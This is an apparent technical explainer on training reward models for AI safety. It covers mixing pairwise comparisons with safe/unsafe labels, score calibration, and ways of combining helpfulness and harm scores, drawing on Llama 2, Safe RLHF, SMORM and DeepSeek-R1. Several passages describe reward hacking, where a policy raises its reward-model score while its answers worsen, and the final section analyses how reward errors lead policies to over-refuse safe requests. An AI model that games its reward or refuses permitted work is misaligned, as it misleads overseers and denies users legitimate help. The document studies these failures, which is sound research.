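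Adding a margin to the comparison loss has a similar effect to giving comparisons more weight. Some developers replace σ(C₁ − C₂) with σ(C₁ − C₂ − m), so that the worse response's cost must exceed the other's by more than m before the loss becomes small. For harmful responses with costs of 2 and 1, a margin of 1 raises the comparison's force from 0.27 to 0.5 and leaves the label's force unchanged. Touvron and colleagues tested margins of up to 3 in their helpfulness model, using larger ones where annotators had a stronger preference. Accuracy on the clearest pairs rose from 79.1 to 80.7 percent, but the scores moved towards two extremes. The team concluded that calibration deserved more work, because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

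### The same problem in search ranking

This problem arose in search and advertising before it arose in reward modelling. Search engines and advertising systems score documents or adverts for a query, much as a reward model scores responses to a prompt. The order of the scores determines what users see. In advertising, the score must also be an accurate probability of a click, because the auction uses it to set prices.

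As in reward modelling, losses that depend only on the order don't change when the same constant is added to every score. Yan, Qin and colleagues (2022) show in *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models* that the average score can therefore drift towards infinity in a system that trains continuously. On one public dataset with relevance grades from 0 to 4, a model trained only to rank had a typical error of about 4,100. A penalty on the model's weights reduced the drift but did not calibrate the scores, and it could make the ranking worse.

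One remedy is to train on order alone, then rescale the scores with a slope that corrects the unit and an intercept that corrects the zero point. This method is called Platt scaling. But a single intercept cannot correct an offset that differs between queries, and rescaling after training does not stop the drift.

Yan and colleagues therefore made the correction during training. They tested a weighted sum of a ranking loss and a label loss, a network with a separate output for each, and a method that adds an imaginary document with a fixed score of 0 to every query. They point out that with a pairwise ranking loss, adding the imaginary document makes the total loss exactly the sum of a comparison loss and a classification loss. A year later, Dai and colleagues used the same method to score harm.

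A Google team added a ranking loss to an advertising model that had been trained only on clicks. After five months of data, a standard measure of ranking quality had improved by 0.9 percent, in a system where an improvement of 0.5 percent is very significant for the business. The average predicted click rate had not changed. A model trained on ranking alone predicted an average click rate 99.6 percent lower than the original model's and also ranked worse.

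### Two losses with different targets

Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2022), in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, argue that the usual sum is still flawed because its two losses are minimised by different scores. Suppose users click one document 90 percent of the time and another 50 percent. The label loss is lowest when each score is the log-odds of a click, which gives 2.2 and 0. The paper's ranking loss, softmax, compares a whole list at once and is lowest when the exponentials of the scores are in the same ratio as the click rates, 90 to 50. The scores must then differ by 0.59 rather than 2.2, so no pair of scores can minimise both losses.

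Their solution changes the ranking loss so that the predicted probabilities, instead of the exponentials of the scores, have to be in the same ratio as the click rates. The log-odds scores then minimise both losses. The next table compares the methods on three public datasets. Higher is better for ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better for label loss.

| Training | Web30K: ranking / label loss | Yahoo: ranking / label loss | Istella: ranking / label loss |
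|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.463 / 0.600 | 0.685 / 0.430 | 0.656 / 0.061 |
| Ranking only, then rescaled | 0.458 / 0.610 | 0.699 / 0.504 | 0.684 / 0.063 |
| Usual sum | 0.467 / 0.624 | 0.701 / 0.463 | 0.686 / 0.064 |
| Compatible losses | 0.468 / 0.603 | 0.705 / 0.419 | 0.690 / 0.063 |

Models trained on the usual sum ranked slightly better than models trained on ranking alone on all three datasets, even though the sum's parts conflict. Their label loss was 4 to 8 percent higher than with labels only. Part of that increase may arise because the researchers chose the final label-only model by its label loss and the others by their ranking. When Yan and colleagues ran tests on two of the same datasets, models trained on the usual sum ranked slightly worse than those trained on ranking alone, so it isn't settled whether the sum helps or hurts ranking.

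On YouTube search, the usual sum improved ranking but made click predictions worse, and Bai and colleagues judged it unsuitable for use. The compatible version improved ranking almost as much, and its effects on click predictions were mixed but smaller. In a live test with millions of users, it raised the share of searches that led to a click by 0.66 percent, and YouTube adopted it.

This conflict comes from the softmax loss, so it doesn't carry over directly to reward models. A Bradley–Terry loss on pairs built from the same clicks has the same target as the label loss. In the example, users click only the first document 45 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.5) and only the second 5 percent of the time. The first therefore wins 90 percent of the pairs in which only one is clicked, so both losses require a score gap of 2.2. If a safety dataset produces a conflict under the joint loss, the likely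 cause is that annotators judge responses differently when comparing them than when labeling them, which a better loss formula would not fix.

The compatible loss would also be a poor fit for harm. Suppose the model gives two dangerous answers a 99 and a 95 percent chance of a "harmful" label. The ratio of these probabilities implies that annotators should pick the first as worse only 51 percent of the time. If they do so 90 percent of the time, the model can match them only by lowering the second answer's probability to 11 percent, which would classify it as safe. The loss works for clicks because a search engine only has to rank results by click probability, whereas a safety model also has to rank answers that are almost certain to get the same label.

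### When comparisons help the labels

Adding a ranking loss can also improve predictions of the labels. Sculley (2010) introduced combined regression and ranking, and reported that it often predicted values as well as regression alone and ordered examples as well as ranking alone. When events were rare, it could predict them better than regression alone.

*Understanding the Ranking Loss for Recommendation with Sparse User Feedback* (2024) offers an explanation based on the size of the gradients. When clicks are rare, the model soon learns to predict a low click probability for every document. For an unclicked document, the gradient of the label loss with respect to the score equals that probability, so the model almost stops learning from the label. Comparing the document with a clicked one produces a larger gradient. The researchers observed this difference during the first pass of training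 on a public advertising dataset.

Harmful responses can be just as rare, especially late in a project. Suppose a model gives a safe response a 2 percent chance of being harmful and a harmful one a 10 percent chance. The "safe" label lowers the safe response's harm score with a gradient of 0.02, while the comparison between the two lowers it with a gradient of 0.15, nearly eight times as large. This benefit comes from pairs with one safe and one harmful response, where the two losses already agree, and it doesn't help the model rank two harmful responses.

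### Llama 2's safety loss

Touvron and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests on a reward model for language-model responses. They trained their safety model on comparisons, with and without an extra loss for separating safe responses from unsafe ones.

| Test | Comparisons only | With safety-label loss |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Safe preferred to unsafe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
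| Both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Unsafe responses detected | 73.0% | 90.4% |

The first four rows give the share of pairs that the model ordered correctly. They show no sign that the conflict in same-label pairs did damage, which should have lowered accuracy on those pairs. Accuracy on them rose slightly, though the gains are small enough to be due to chance.

Accuracy may not have had much room to fall, though. The model without the label loss got only 56 and 59.5 percent of these pairs right, and guessing would get 50 percent. Same-label pairs are often close, and the safety model was right on only 55.3 percent of the pairs in which annotators saw a negligible difference or were unsure. A test on pairs that clearly differ in severity, such as a rude joke and instructions for a weapon, could show an effect that is not visible in these pairs.

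Some of the comparisons may not have been about safety. The team found that mixing 10 percent helpfulness data into the safety model's training was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe. Annotators who see two safe responses probably choose the more helpful one at least some of the time. If so, the comparison and the label measure different things, and the score for safe responses partly measures helpfulness.

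The rise in detection is the largest effect in the table but the hardest to interpret. Detection is the share of unsafe responses with a predicted probability of safety below 0.5. Subtracting a constant from every score would raise that share without making the model better at separating safe from unsafe responses, and would also flag more safe ones. Touvron and colleagues don't give the false-alarm rate at this threshold. They report that at the lower threshold of 0.15, which they used to train the policy, the safety model detected 55 percent of unsafe responses and was right about 89 percent of those it flagged. If 44 percent of the test responses were unsafe, as in the data overall, it wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the safe ones. The better accuracy on mixed pairs also suggests that the label loss did more than shift the scores, although accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, compared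 with 17 for detection.

### The accuracy of the Safe RLHF cost model

Dai and colleagues tested their cost model after each round of data collection. They also trained a unified version on a balanced sample from all three rounds.

| Data | Pairs in the right order | Responses with the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| Round 2 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| Round 3 | 74.2% | 85.9% |
| All rounds | 70.4% | 85.8% |

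One score can evidently do both tasks fairly well, and its ranking may be close to the best the data allow. If crowdworkers make errors independently and at the same rate, their 66.5 percent agreement about safety means that each is right about 79 percent of the time. A perfect model would then match one crowdworker's choice in about 79 percent of pairs.

Label accuracy probably fell after the first round because the data got harder. The later responses came from safer models, and the researchers had begun writing prompts designed to make those models respond unsafely, so there were probably more borderline cases. The penalty on large costs also began in the second round, but it pulls costs only mildly towards 0, which shouldn't change the sign of many.

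The team doesn't compare this model's accuracy with that of models trained on only one kind of judgment, so these figures can't be used to determine what was lost in joint training. When the team compares the model with a safety classifier, it compares the policies trained on each score. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the unit is right. In the last two rounds, policy training aimed for an average cost of −3 or lower instead of 0. If the model is calibrated, a cost of −3 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of a "harmful" label, but a model with the wrong unit could have the same accuracy and a very different chance at −3.

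### Severity pairs in a configurable reward model

The most recent evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues' configurable model, which takes a written safety policy as input along with the conversation. Each of its comparisons pairs the same response with two versions of a guideline, and the score should be higher under the more lenient version. The paper's formula reverses the two versions, apparently by mistake, since the trained model gives higher scores under permissive rules.

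To create the guideline pairs, a language model divided each category of harm into narrower types and ordered them by severity. It then wrote lenient guidelines that banned only the worst types and stricter ones that banned more. Because the guidelines did not always come out as intended, the researchers kept a pair only if they could be confident that the stricter version flagged at least 95 percent of the conversations that the lenient one flagged. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and found that 85 had the intended order.

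The team trained three versions of the model, which is based on Llama 3.1 8B. The full model had both the guideline pairs and a second addition, which inserted new categories into the policies and changed the labels to match. The "-CCA" version had the guideline pairs but not the second addition, and the "-SA" version had neither. The next table also includes Llama 3.1 8B before this training. F1 combines the share of harmful responses detected with the share of flags that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. Calibration error is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

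| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | -SA | -CCA | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of guidelines, BeaverTails | 60.5% | 58.3% | 76.2% | 78.2% |
| Order of guidelines, WildGuardMix | 59.8% | 57.4% | 65.7% | 64.8% |
| Order of responses, Safe RLHF | 64.2% | 66.1% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| F1, BeaverTails | 0.762 | 0.898 | 0.910 | 0.911 |
| F1, WildGuardMix | 0.912 | 0.936 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| F1, CoSApien | 0.814 | 0.824 | 0.815 | 0.946 |
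| Calibration error, BeaverTails | 0.144 | 0.056 | 0.049 | 0.017 |
| Calibration error, WildGuardMix | 0.110 | 0.057 | 0.033 | 0.047 |
| Calibration error, CoSApien | 0.169 | 0.141 | 0.123 | 0.076 |

Comparing -SA with -CCA isolates the effect of the guideline pairs. Adding the pairs raised accuracy at ordering the guidelines on BeaverTails from 58.3 to 76.2 percent. Classification improved slightly on two datasets and worsened slightly on CoSApien, a set of 200 prompts with unusual policies. Calibration improved on all three. The pairs therefore did not noticeably harm the model's use of labels.

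The step from -CCA to the full model tests the reverse, because it added 260,000 labelled examples and no comparisons. The full model ordered responses almost as accurately, at 76.3 percent, down from 76.6. The paper attributes most of the improvement in calibration to the guideline pairs, but on BeaverTails and CoSApien the new categories reduced calibration error more than the pairs did. The area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well the scores separate harmful from safe responses across all thresholds, fell from 0.980 to 0.965 on BeaverTails and from 0.985 to 0.951 on WildGuardMix.

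The -SA version was slightly worse at ordering guidelines than Llama 3.1 was before this training. On BeaverTails, its scores under a strict and a lenient guideline differed by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.51 for the original model. Training dominated by labels seems to have made the scores less sensitive to strictness, which is the kind of loss the theory predicts. But a simpler explanation is that most of the labels followed a few fixed policies, so the model learned to rely less on the guidelines' wording.

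The guideline results are also weaker evidence about severity than they seem. When annotators compare two responses to a prompt, the harm u differs and the threshold t is the same, whereas a guideline pair keeps the response and its harm fixed and changes only the threshold. Guideline pairs therefore teach the model how a policy's wording moves the threshold, but not directly which of two responses is worse. The test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the results don't directly measure whether the model can tell which response is worse.

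The Safe RLHF row is better evidence because it compares different responses. Accuracy rose from 66.1 to 76.6 percent when the researchers added the guideline pairs. Training also included 83,000 pairs of responses from the Safe RLHF data, and the paper's description implies that -SA kept them. If so, learning about thresholds also helped the model rank responses, perhaps because the model can learn which types of harm are worst from a guideline that bans only those. It would also mean that none of the three versions trained on labels alone, so the experiment would measure the effect of adding more comparisons to a model that already had some.

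In a smaller test with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, Jiang and colleagues added a margin to the comparison loss. On CoSApien, F1 fell from 0.890 with no margin to 0.842 with a margin of 0.5 and 0.757 with a margin of 1, while calibration error rose from 0.067 to 0.097 and 0.145. The researchers attribute this to their filter showing which guideline is stricter but not by how much, so a fixed margin imposes a gap between scores that the data don't support. The same objection applies to two responses labelled harmful, because an annotator who picks the worse one has not said how much worse it is.

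## Separate heads, separate models and training in stages

A developer who doesn't want one score to satisfy both losses can give each kind of judgment its own output on a shared network, give each its own reward model, or train one model on labels first and comparisons afterwards. All three reduce the conflict during training. But the policy still needs a single reward for each response, so the developer has to work out later how the two scales relate.

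### Two heads on one network

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, study a design called SMORM. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of features, f. One head multiplies the features by weights w to give a preference score. Another multiplies them by weights V to predict ratings of several attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The loss is the average of

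−log σ(w·f₁ − w·f₂)

over pairs in which annotators preferred response 1, plus the average of

‖V·f − ratings‖²

over rated responses. The pairs and the ratings can come from different datasets. No term compares the outputs of the two heads, so each can have its own zero point and unit. The extra head adds almost no computing cost, because the large network still runs once per response.

The researchers wanted to reduce reward hacking, in which a policy's reward-model scores keep rising while its answers get worse. They built reward models on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and optimised a policy against each one, using prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment. In one test they used reinforcement learning, and in another they picked the highest-scoring of up to 405 responses to each prompt. SMORM's gold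 scores rose steadily in both tests and beat every alternative, even when the researchers used only the preference head. One alternative, adding up the scores of two separately trained models, did worse than a preference model alone when picking the best response, because the rating model was weak.

The next table gives accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, which mostly tests whether a model scores a refusal above a compliant answer to an unsafe request.

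| Base model and number of comparisons | Comparisons only | SMORM preference head | Ratings only | SMORM rating head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 66.2% | 81.1% | 57.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 73.8% | 78.8% | 46.1% | 61.5% |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 64.9% | 80.5% | 54.3% | 83.6% |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 68.6% | 86.4% |

Sharing a network helped the rating head in every case, by 15 to 29 points. It helped the preference head by about 15 points when comparisons were scarce. With ten times as many comparisons, the gain shrank to 5 points for the smaller model and disappeared for the larger one.

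These gains did not come from safety labels. The runs with 40,000 comparisons used ratings from Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, whose collectors excluded unsafe content (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). The experiment shows that ratings of general quality can improve a model's safety comparisons, perhaps by giving it better features, but it doesn't show how well one network would learn from both comparisons and "safe" or "unsafe" labels.

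Averaging the two heads' scores after training can lower accuracy. In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues report safety results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on comparisons alone gave 79.8 percent accuracy, and SMORM's preference head reached 80.7 percent, but averaging the scores of the two heads gave 74.5 percent. That average combines a preference score that has no fixed range with ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, some of which concern verbosity and complexity.

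### What the SMORM theorems assume

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the preference head works so well alone. Let s be its score for a response and m the average of the predicted attribute ratings. Under their assumptions,

m ≥ cs − ε,

where c reflects how strongly the attributes rise with the preference score, and ε is a constant that allows for error. If c is positive, a high preference score guarantees a minimum average rating. The researchers assume that attributes and preferences do not correlate negatively overall, since people usually prefer responses that are more correct, coherent and helpful.

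The assumption is much less likely to hold when the comparisons concern helpfulness and the attribute is safety. In the cleaning products example, suppose the refusal, the partial answer and the full answer have preference scores of −1, 0 and 1, and safety ratings of 1, 1 and −1. On the best-fitting line, the safety rating falls by one point for each one-point rise in preference score. Because this correlation is negative, c becomes 0 in the proof, and the bound no longer depends on the preference score. A policy could then earn the highest preference score by giving the full answer, which is the only unsafe response.

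The theorem can also hold while safety gets worse, because it concerns an average across attributes. Suppose helpfulness, correctness and coherence each rise by 0.6 for every one-point rise in preference, while safety falls by 1. The average still rises by 0.2, so c is positive. A developer who wants a guarantee about safety has to check the safety attribute separately.

Negative correlations of this kind occur in practice. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a Meta model trained on a million chatbot responses, each labelled by whether the user reacted with a heart. Its predictions correlated positively with helpfulness but negatively with safety, partly because users rarely react to refusals with a heart. Removing such examples with a safety classifier barely helped.

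Another SMORM theorem, which is more robust to this problem, shows that with enough data, training the heads together lowers the error of both, because each dataset carries information about the shared weights. The proof adds up squared terms, which are positive whether an attribute rises or falls with preference. A network can therefore learn something about harm from helpfulness data even when the two conflict, since the heads can give the same feature opposite signs. But the theorem assumes that one set of shared weights can fit both kinds of data. If the network is too small for that, improving the shared layers' fit to one kind may still worsen their fit to the other.

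Separate heads are a sensible default for a developer who has many judgments of one kind and few of the other. They help most with the scarcer kind, and the developer can inspect the two scores separately before deciding how to use them.

### The Pragma-VL comparison

*Pragma-VL* compares three designs that all use both a ranking loss and a regression loss. GPT-4o rated responses from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and chose how to weight the two ratings for each query. It might put all the weight on helpfulness for a harmless question and all of it on harmlessness for a request for something illegal. Each design had to predict the weighted total.

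The single-head design predicts only the weighted total. The sequential design first learns the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, then freezes those heads and trains a small network to turn their outputs into the total. The parallel design learns all three scores at once. The table gives accuracy on pairs whose labelled scores differ by at least 2, except in the final column, where they differ by at least 4.

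| Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted total | Weighted total, clearer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | – | – | 79.1% | 81.4% |
| Sequential heads | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| Parallel heads | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% | 98.7% |

The 17-point gap between one head and parallel heads doesn't measure how much is lost by mixing formats, because every design mixes them. The parallel design has more supervision as well as more outputs, since it learns from three numbers per response and the single head learns from one. The paper's theoretical argument for parallel heads, which extends the one for SMORM, relies on this extra information.

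The sequential design has a different weakness, because the right weights depend on the query and its final network receives only the two predicted ratings. Suppose response A is rated 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while B is rated 0 and 1. A should win on a query where only helpfulness counts, and B on one where only harmlessness does. The final network receives the same numbers for both queries, so it must choose the same response. The parallel design's head for the weighted total has access to features of the query, so it can learn the difference.

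The labels also limit the comparison, because the preference pairs come from GPT-4o's ratings and so cannot contradict the absolute scores as human judgments do. The accuracy figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, including any consistent mistakes. A fairer test would use independently collected judgments, give every design the same targets, and let each one use the query.

### Fully separate models

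Separate reward models also remove the conflict in the shared layers. *DeepSeek-R1* trains its helpfulness model on pairs and its safety model on labels. For the helpfulness data, the developers had an earlier DeepSeek model judge each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and kept only pairs with an average score difference above 1. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses.

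The helpfulness model also scores only the final answer, while the safety model scores the answer together with the reasoning before it. A single score for both purposes would have required a compromise on which text to include as well.

During reinforcement learning, each general query belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the matching model scores its responses. GRPO then standardises the rewards within each group of 16 responses. Since no group contains scores from both models, a difference in their units has little effect. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) reports using the same arrangement to train a model that extracts text from documents on several tasks. Each output gets the reward for its own task, which is then standardised within the group. These rewards come from automatic checks instead of human judgments, so the report shows that developers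 still use this kind of routing but not how well it works for safety.

Routing by query means that each answer is scored for either helpfulness or safety, but not both. If the question about cleaning products is put in the helpfulness set because it looks routine, the safety model never scores the answers to it. If it is put in the safety set, the careful partial answer gets no extra reward for being more useful than the refusal.

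Standardising within a group also discards the zero point that the safety labels provided. If the safety model gives three responses probabilities of 0.98, 0.50 and 0.02 of being safe, GRPO turns them into 1.22, 0 and −1.22. It turns 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 into the same three values, so the policy learns to avoid the response rated 0.97 as strongly as the one rated 0.02. The developers could prevent this by giving the same reward to every response above some level of safety.

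Some parts of the total reward still depend on units. *DeepSeek-R1* adds small rewards for correct formatting and for staying in one language to the model-based reward before standardising the total. The language reward therefore matters more for a prompt whose safety scores are close together than for one whose scores are spread widely. The developers used the reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

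Llama 2 is an earlier example of separate models. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because it expected a single model to struggle with both. The safety model ordered 64.5 percent of the safety pairs correctly, compared with 62.8 percent for the helpfulness model. On helpfulness pairs, the safety model scored 56.2 percent and the helpfulness model 63.2 percent. Both models learned mainly from comparisons, though the safety model was also trained with the extra label loss described earlier.

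The developers then had to combine the scores with the threshold rule, which can give a less safe response a higher reward near the threshold. For a prompt with no risk tag, a response with a safety probability of 0.14 is below the limit of 0.15, so its reward is the log-odds of its safety score, −1.8. A slightly safer response at 0.16 is rewarded on its helpfulness score instead. If its helpfulness score is 0.05, its reward is −2.9, which is lower than the less safe response's. The developers later centred and rescaled the rewards, but that doesn't change their order. Two separate models may each be accurate and still produce a bad reward if their scores are used interchangeably.

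Separate models suit a developer whose safety policy changes often, because new safety labels require retraining only the safety model. They also make sense when the two kinds of judgment apply to different prompts or different parts of a response. Their main disadvantages are that running two large networks takes more compute and that the models can't benefit from shared features.

### Ratings first, comparisons second

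A developer who wants a single score can also train on the two formats one after the other. *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes the clearest test of this. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt on a five-point scale, then said which they preferred and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers removed pairs on which annotators disagreed too much or had no clear preference on average, leaving 7,118 pairs.

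The difference between two helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference. The same people gave both judgments in one sitting, so the correlation probably overstates how well the formats agree. The comparisons still added information, because when two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5 percent of the time.

The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on helpfulness ratings, on comparisons, and on ratings followed by comparisons. They multiplied the loss for each pair by the strength of preference, from 1 to 3, so that clear preferences counted more. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

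| Training | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Comparisons only | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Ratings, then comparisons | 93.7% | 94.3% |

The two formats did about equally well alone, and training in stages did slightly better overall. The gain over ratings alone was small and, on a test of 2,985 pairs, could be due to chance. The gain also depended on the weighting by strength. With an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss in the second stage, accuracy was 92.7 percent, slightly below that of the ratings-only model. Safety accuracy did not improve, which isn't surprising because the dataset has no unsafe content.

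The ranking improved, but the scores lost their original meaning. The ratings-only model usually gives scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. After the second stage, the researchers pushed the weights further in the direction that training on comparisons had moved them, which raised overall accuracy to 94.1 percent. The final model's benchmark scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. Some of that spread may come from the extra step, but the scores were no longer tied to the rating scale once training switched to the comparison loss.

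*HelpSteer2-Preference* therefore recommends the ratings model for filtering data by a fixed threshold and the comparison model for reinforcement learning. For safety, a developer could keep the label-trained model from the first stage to decide whether a response is acceptable, and use the final model only to rank responses to the same prompt. Rescaling the final scores against the labels would take less work but, as in search ranking, would not remove the prompt offsets. Training on the labels last might preserve the zero point better, though the experiment didn't test that order.

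Staged training is most useful when a developer needs one accurate ranking model and has no plan to read its scores as grades.

### Adding and multiplying scores

With separate heads or models, a developer can add the scores, multiply probabilities derived from them, or set a threshold on one while maximising the other. Adding them is the most common choice, but the result depends on the units of each score. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining probabilities instead.

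The researchers want a policy whose responses are good in every respect, with "good" defined separately for each quality. If a model learned from labels on single responses, the probability that a response is good is σ(r), where r is the model's score. This doesn't work for a model trained on comparisons, because its scores can include an offset that depends on the prompt. The researchers therefore pick a reference response for each prompt and call a response good if it would beat the reference. The probability of that is σ(r − r_ref), in which the offset cancels. The reward for each quality is the log of its probability, and the total reward is the sum of these logs. If the judgments are independent, this sum is the log of the probability that the response is good in every respect.

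This gives a way to combine the two formats. Suppose a helpfulness model trained on comparisons scores the three answers about cleaning products −3, 0 and 3 relative to a reference, and a safety model trained on labels scores them 2, 1 and −2.

| Response | Helpful | Safe | Sum of scores | Sum with helpfulness doubled | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5% | 88% | −1 | −4 | 4% |
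| Partial answer | 50% | 73% | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| Full harmful answer | 95% | 12% | 1 | 4 | 11% |

The plain sum is the same for the partial answer and the harmful one, because the harmful answer's great helpfulness makes up for its lack of safety. If the helpfulness model happens to use a unit half as large, all its scores double and the harmful answer wins easily. The product is higher for the partial answer in both cases, because that answer's chance of being helpful stays at 50 percent, while the harmful answer's chance of being both helpful and safe can't exceed 12 percent.

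Independence is a strong assumption, since an annotator who finds an answer dangerous may also call it unhelpful. The assumption doesn't affect the outcome in this example, because whatever the correlation, the chance of being both helpful and safe is between 23 and 50 percent for the partial answer and between 7 and 12 percent for the harmful one. When two responses have closer probabilities, the correlation could change which one wins.

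A wrong zero point is more serious. If the safety model adds 5 to every score for this prompt, all three responses appear to be at least 95 percent safe. The harmful answer then has a 91 percent chance of being both, and it ranks first. Multiplying probabilities makes the result less sensitive to units, but it depends on the safety labels to set the prompt's level correctly.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the method with two reward models trained on comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They counted a response as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median for both qualities. The transformed rewards did better than the best weighted sum, whether the researchers used reinforcement learning or picked the best of up to 191 responses. The resulting policies also produced fewer responses that scored very well on one quality and badly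 on the other.

Both parts of the transformation mattered in a test on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference score made no difference without the log-sigmoid, and the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 did worse than the untransformed reward. The theory predicts both results. The test of combined rewards used only prompts from the helpfulness data for reinforcement learning, so it isn't strong evidence about requests for dangerous information.

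The choice of reference also sets the standard a response must meet. For harmlessness alone, the researchers used a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that", so a response counts as harmless only if it would beat a refusal. With the safety scores in the table, the partial answer would have a 27 percent chance of beating the refusal, compared with a 73 percent chance of being labelled safe. A developer who has safety labels can use the annotators' threshold instead.

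### Standardising each score before adding

Several 2026 papers handle differences in units by standardising rewards inside GRPO. The usual procedure adds the rewards first and then standardises the sum. *Decomposer* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to turn music into programs, warns that a reward with high variance can then dominate the others, whatever weights the developer intended. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that this order also loses information, because responses with the same total get the same update even when their individual rewards differ.

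*GDPO* (2026) reverses the order. It standardises each reward within the group, adds the results, and rescales the totals across the batch. For the scores above, helpfulness becomes −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and safety becomes 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37. The sums are −0.24 for the refusal, 0.39 for the partial answer and −0.15 for the harmful one. The partial answer has the highest total, and still would if either model used a different unit or added a constant to all its scores for the prompt.

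But removing the prompt's level also removes the safety threshold. Suppose the prompt is about baking bread, the helpfulness scores are the same as before, and the safety scores are 5.02, 5.01 and 4.98. All three answers are more than 99 percent likely to be safe, so the fullest one should rank first. *GDPO* would give them the same totals as before and rank the partial answer first, because standardising makes a trivial difference in safety count as much as a serious one. Multiplying the probabilities would correctly rank the full answer first.

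*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues more broadly that adding standardised rewards still weights them implicitly, and that conflicting preferences can still push the policy's parameters in opposite directions. With equal weights after standardisation, one standard deviation of helpfulness counts as much as one of safety, and the size of a standard deviation depends on which responses the policy produced.

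The better rule therefore depends on whether the developer has reliable safety labels for the kinds of prompt in training. If so, a threshold or a product of probabilities uses the zero point that annotators supplied. If the safety model has learned only from comparisons, the absolute level of its scores is uncertain, and standardising them or subtracting a reference score avoids treating an arbitrary offset as a safety judgment.

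## Effects on refusal

Over-refusal means declining a request that a model could have answered safely. Errors in a reward model can cause it because reinforcement learning makes a policy more likely to produce whichever response earns the highest total reward. A refusal scores competitively on almost every prompt, since it is nearly always safe and the same few sentences fit any request. The policy may therefore learn to refuse if the reward model scores a careful answer slightly too low, or to give a harmful answer if the reward model scores that answer too high.

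### Safe answers that look unsafe

A developer with one score for helpfulness and another for harm can subtract one from the other:

total reward = helpfulness − ν × cost,

where ν is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a careful answer to the question about cleaning products has a helpfulness of 3 and a cost of −0.5, while a refusal has a helpfulness of 0 and a cost of −3. Both costs are below 0, so both responses count as safe, and the answer wins until ν reaches 1.2. If the cost model wrongly gives the answer a cost of +0.5, the refusal wins as soon as ν passes 0.86. At a weight of 1, that error decides the outcome.

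| Response | Helpfulness | Cost | Total reward at ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer, correct cost | 3 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Careful answer, mistaken cost | 3 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| Refusal | 0 | −3 | 3 |

Cost estimates that are too low produce harmful answers. A full harmful answer with a helpfulness of 4 and a cost of 2 would total 2, less than the refusal. If the cost model instead scored its cost as 0, it would total 4, more than any response in the table.

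A prompt offset alone does no harm under this formula. If the cost model also added 1 to the refusal's cost, the offset would cancel and the answer would still rank above the refusal at any weight below 1.2. An error does harm when it affects answers but not refusals. Such an error is plausible because refusals look much the same on every prompt and are easy to score, whereas a safe answer about poisonous gas shares much of its vocabulary with a dangerous one.

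An offset causes refusals when the developer compares costs with a fixed limit. Dai and colleagues adjust the weight on cost during training, raising it when the policy's average cost is over the limit and lowering it when the average is under. Suppose the limit is 0 and the policy is trained on a single prompt, where the correct costs are −0.5 for answering and −3 for refusing. The policy can then always answer, and the weight falls towards 0. If the cost model adds 1 to both costs, making them 0.5 and −2, the policy has to refuse 20 percent of the time to bring the average down to 0. In real training one weight applies to every prompt, so inflated costs on some prompts can increase refusals on others.

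### Refusals that win on harm alone

Even with correct costs, the refusal in the example has a higher total than the answer once ν passes 1.2, because each increase of 1 in ν adds 2.5 to the refusal's total relative to the answer's. That gap of 2.5 comes from the harm comparisons and means that annotators would pick the refusal as less harmful 92 percent of the time.

Training keeps pushing the policy towards refusal even after its answers have crossed the safety threshold, and a stricter limit strengthens that push. Dai and colleagues aimed for an average cost of −3 in their later rounds, so a policy that gave only answers with a cost of −0.5 would have missed the target even though every answer counted as safe.

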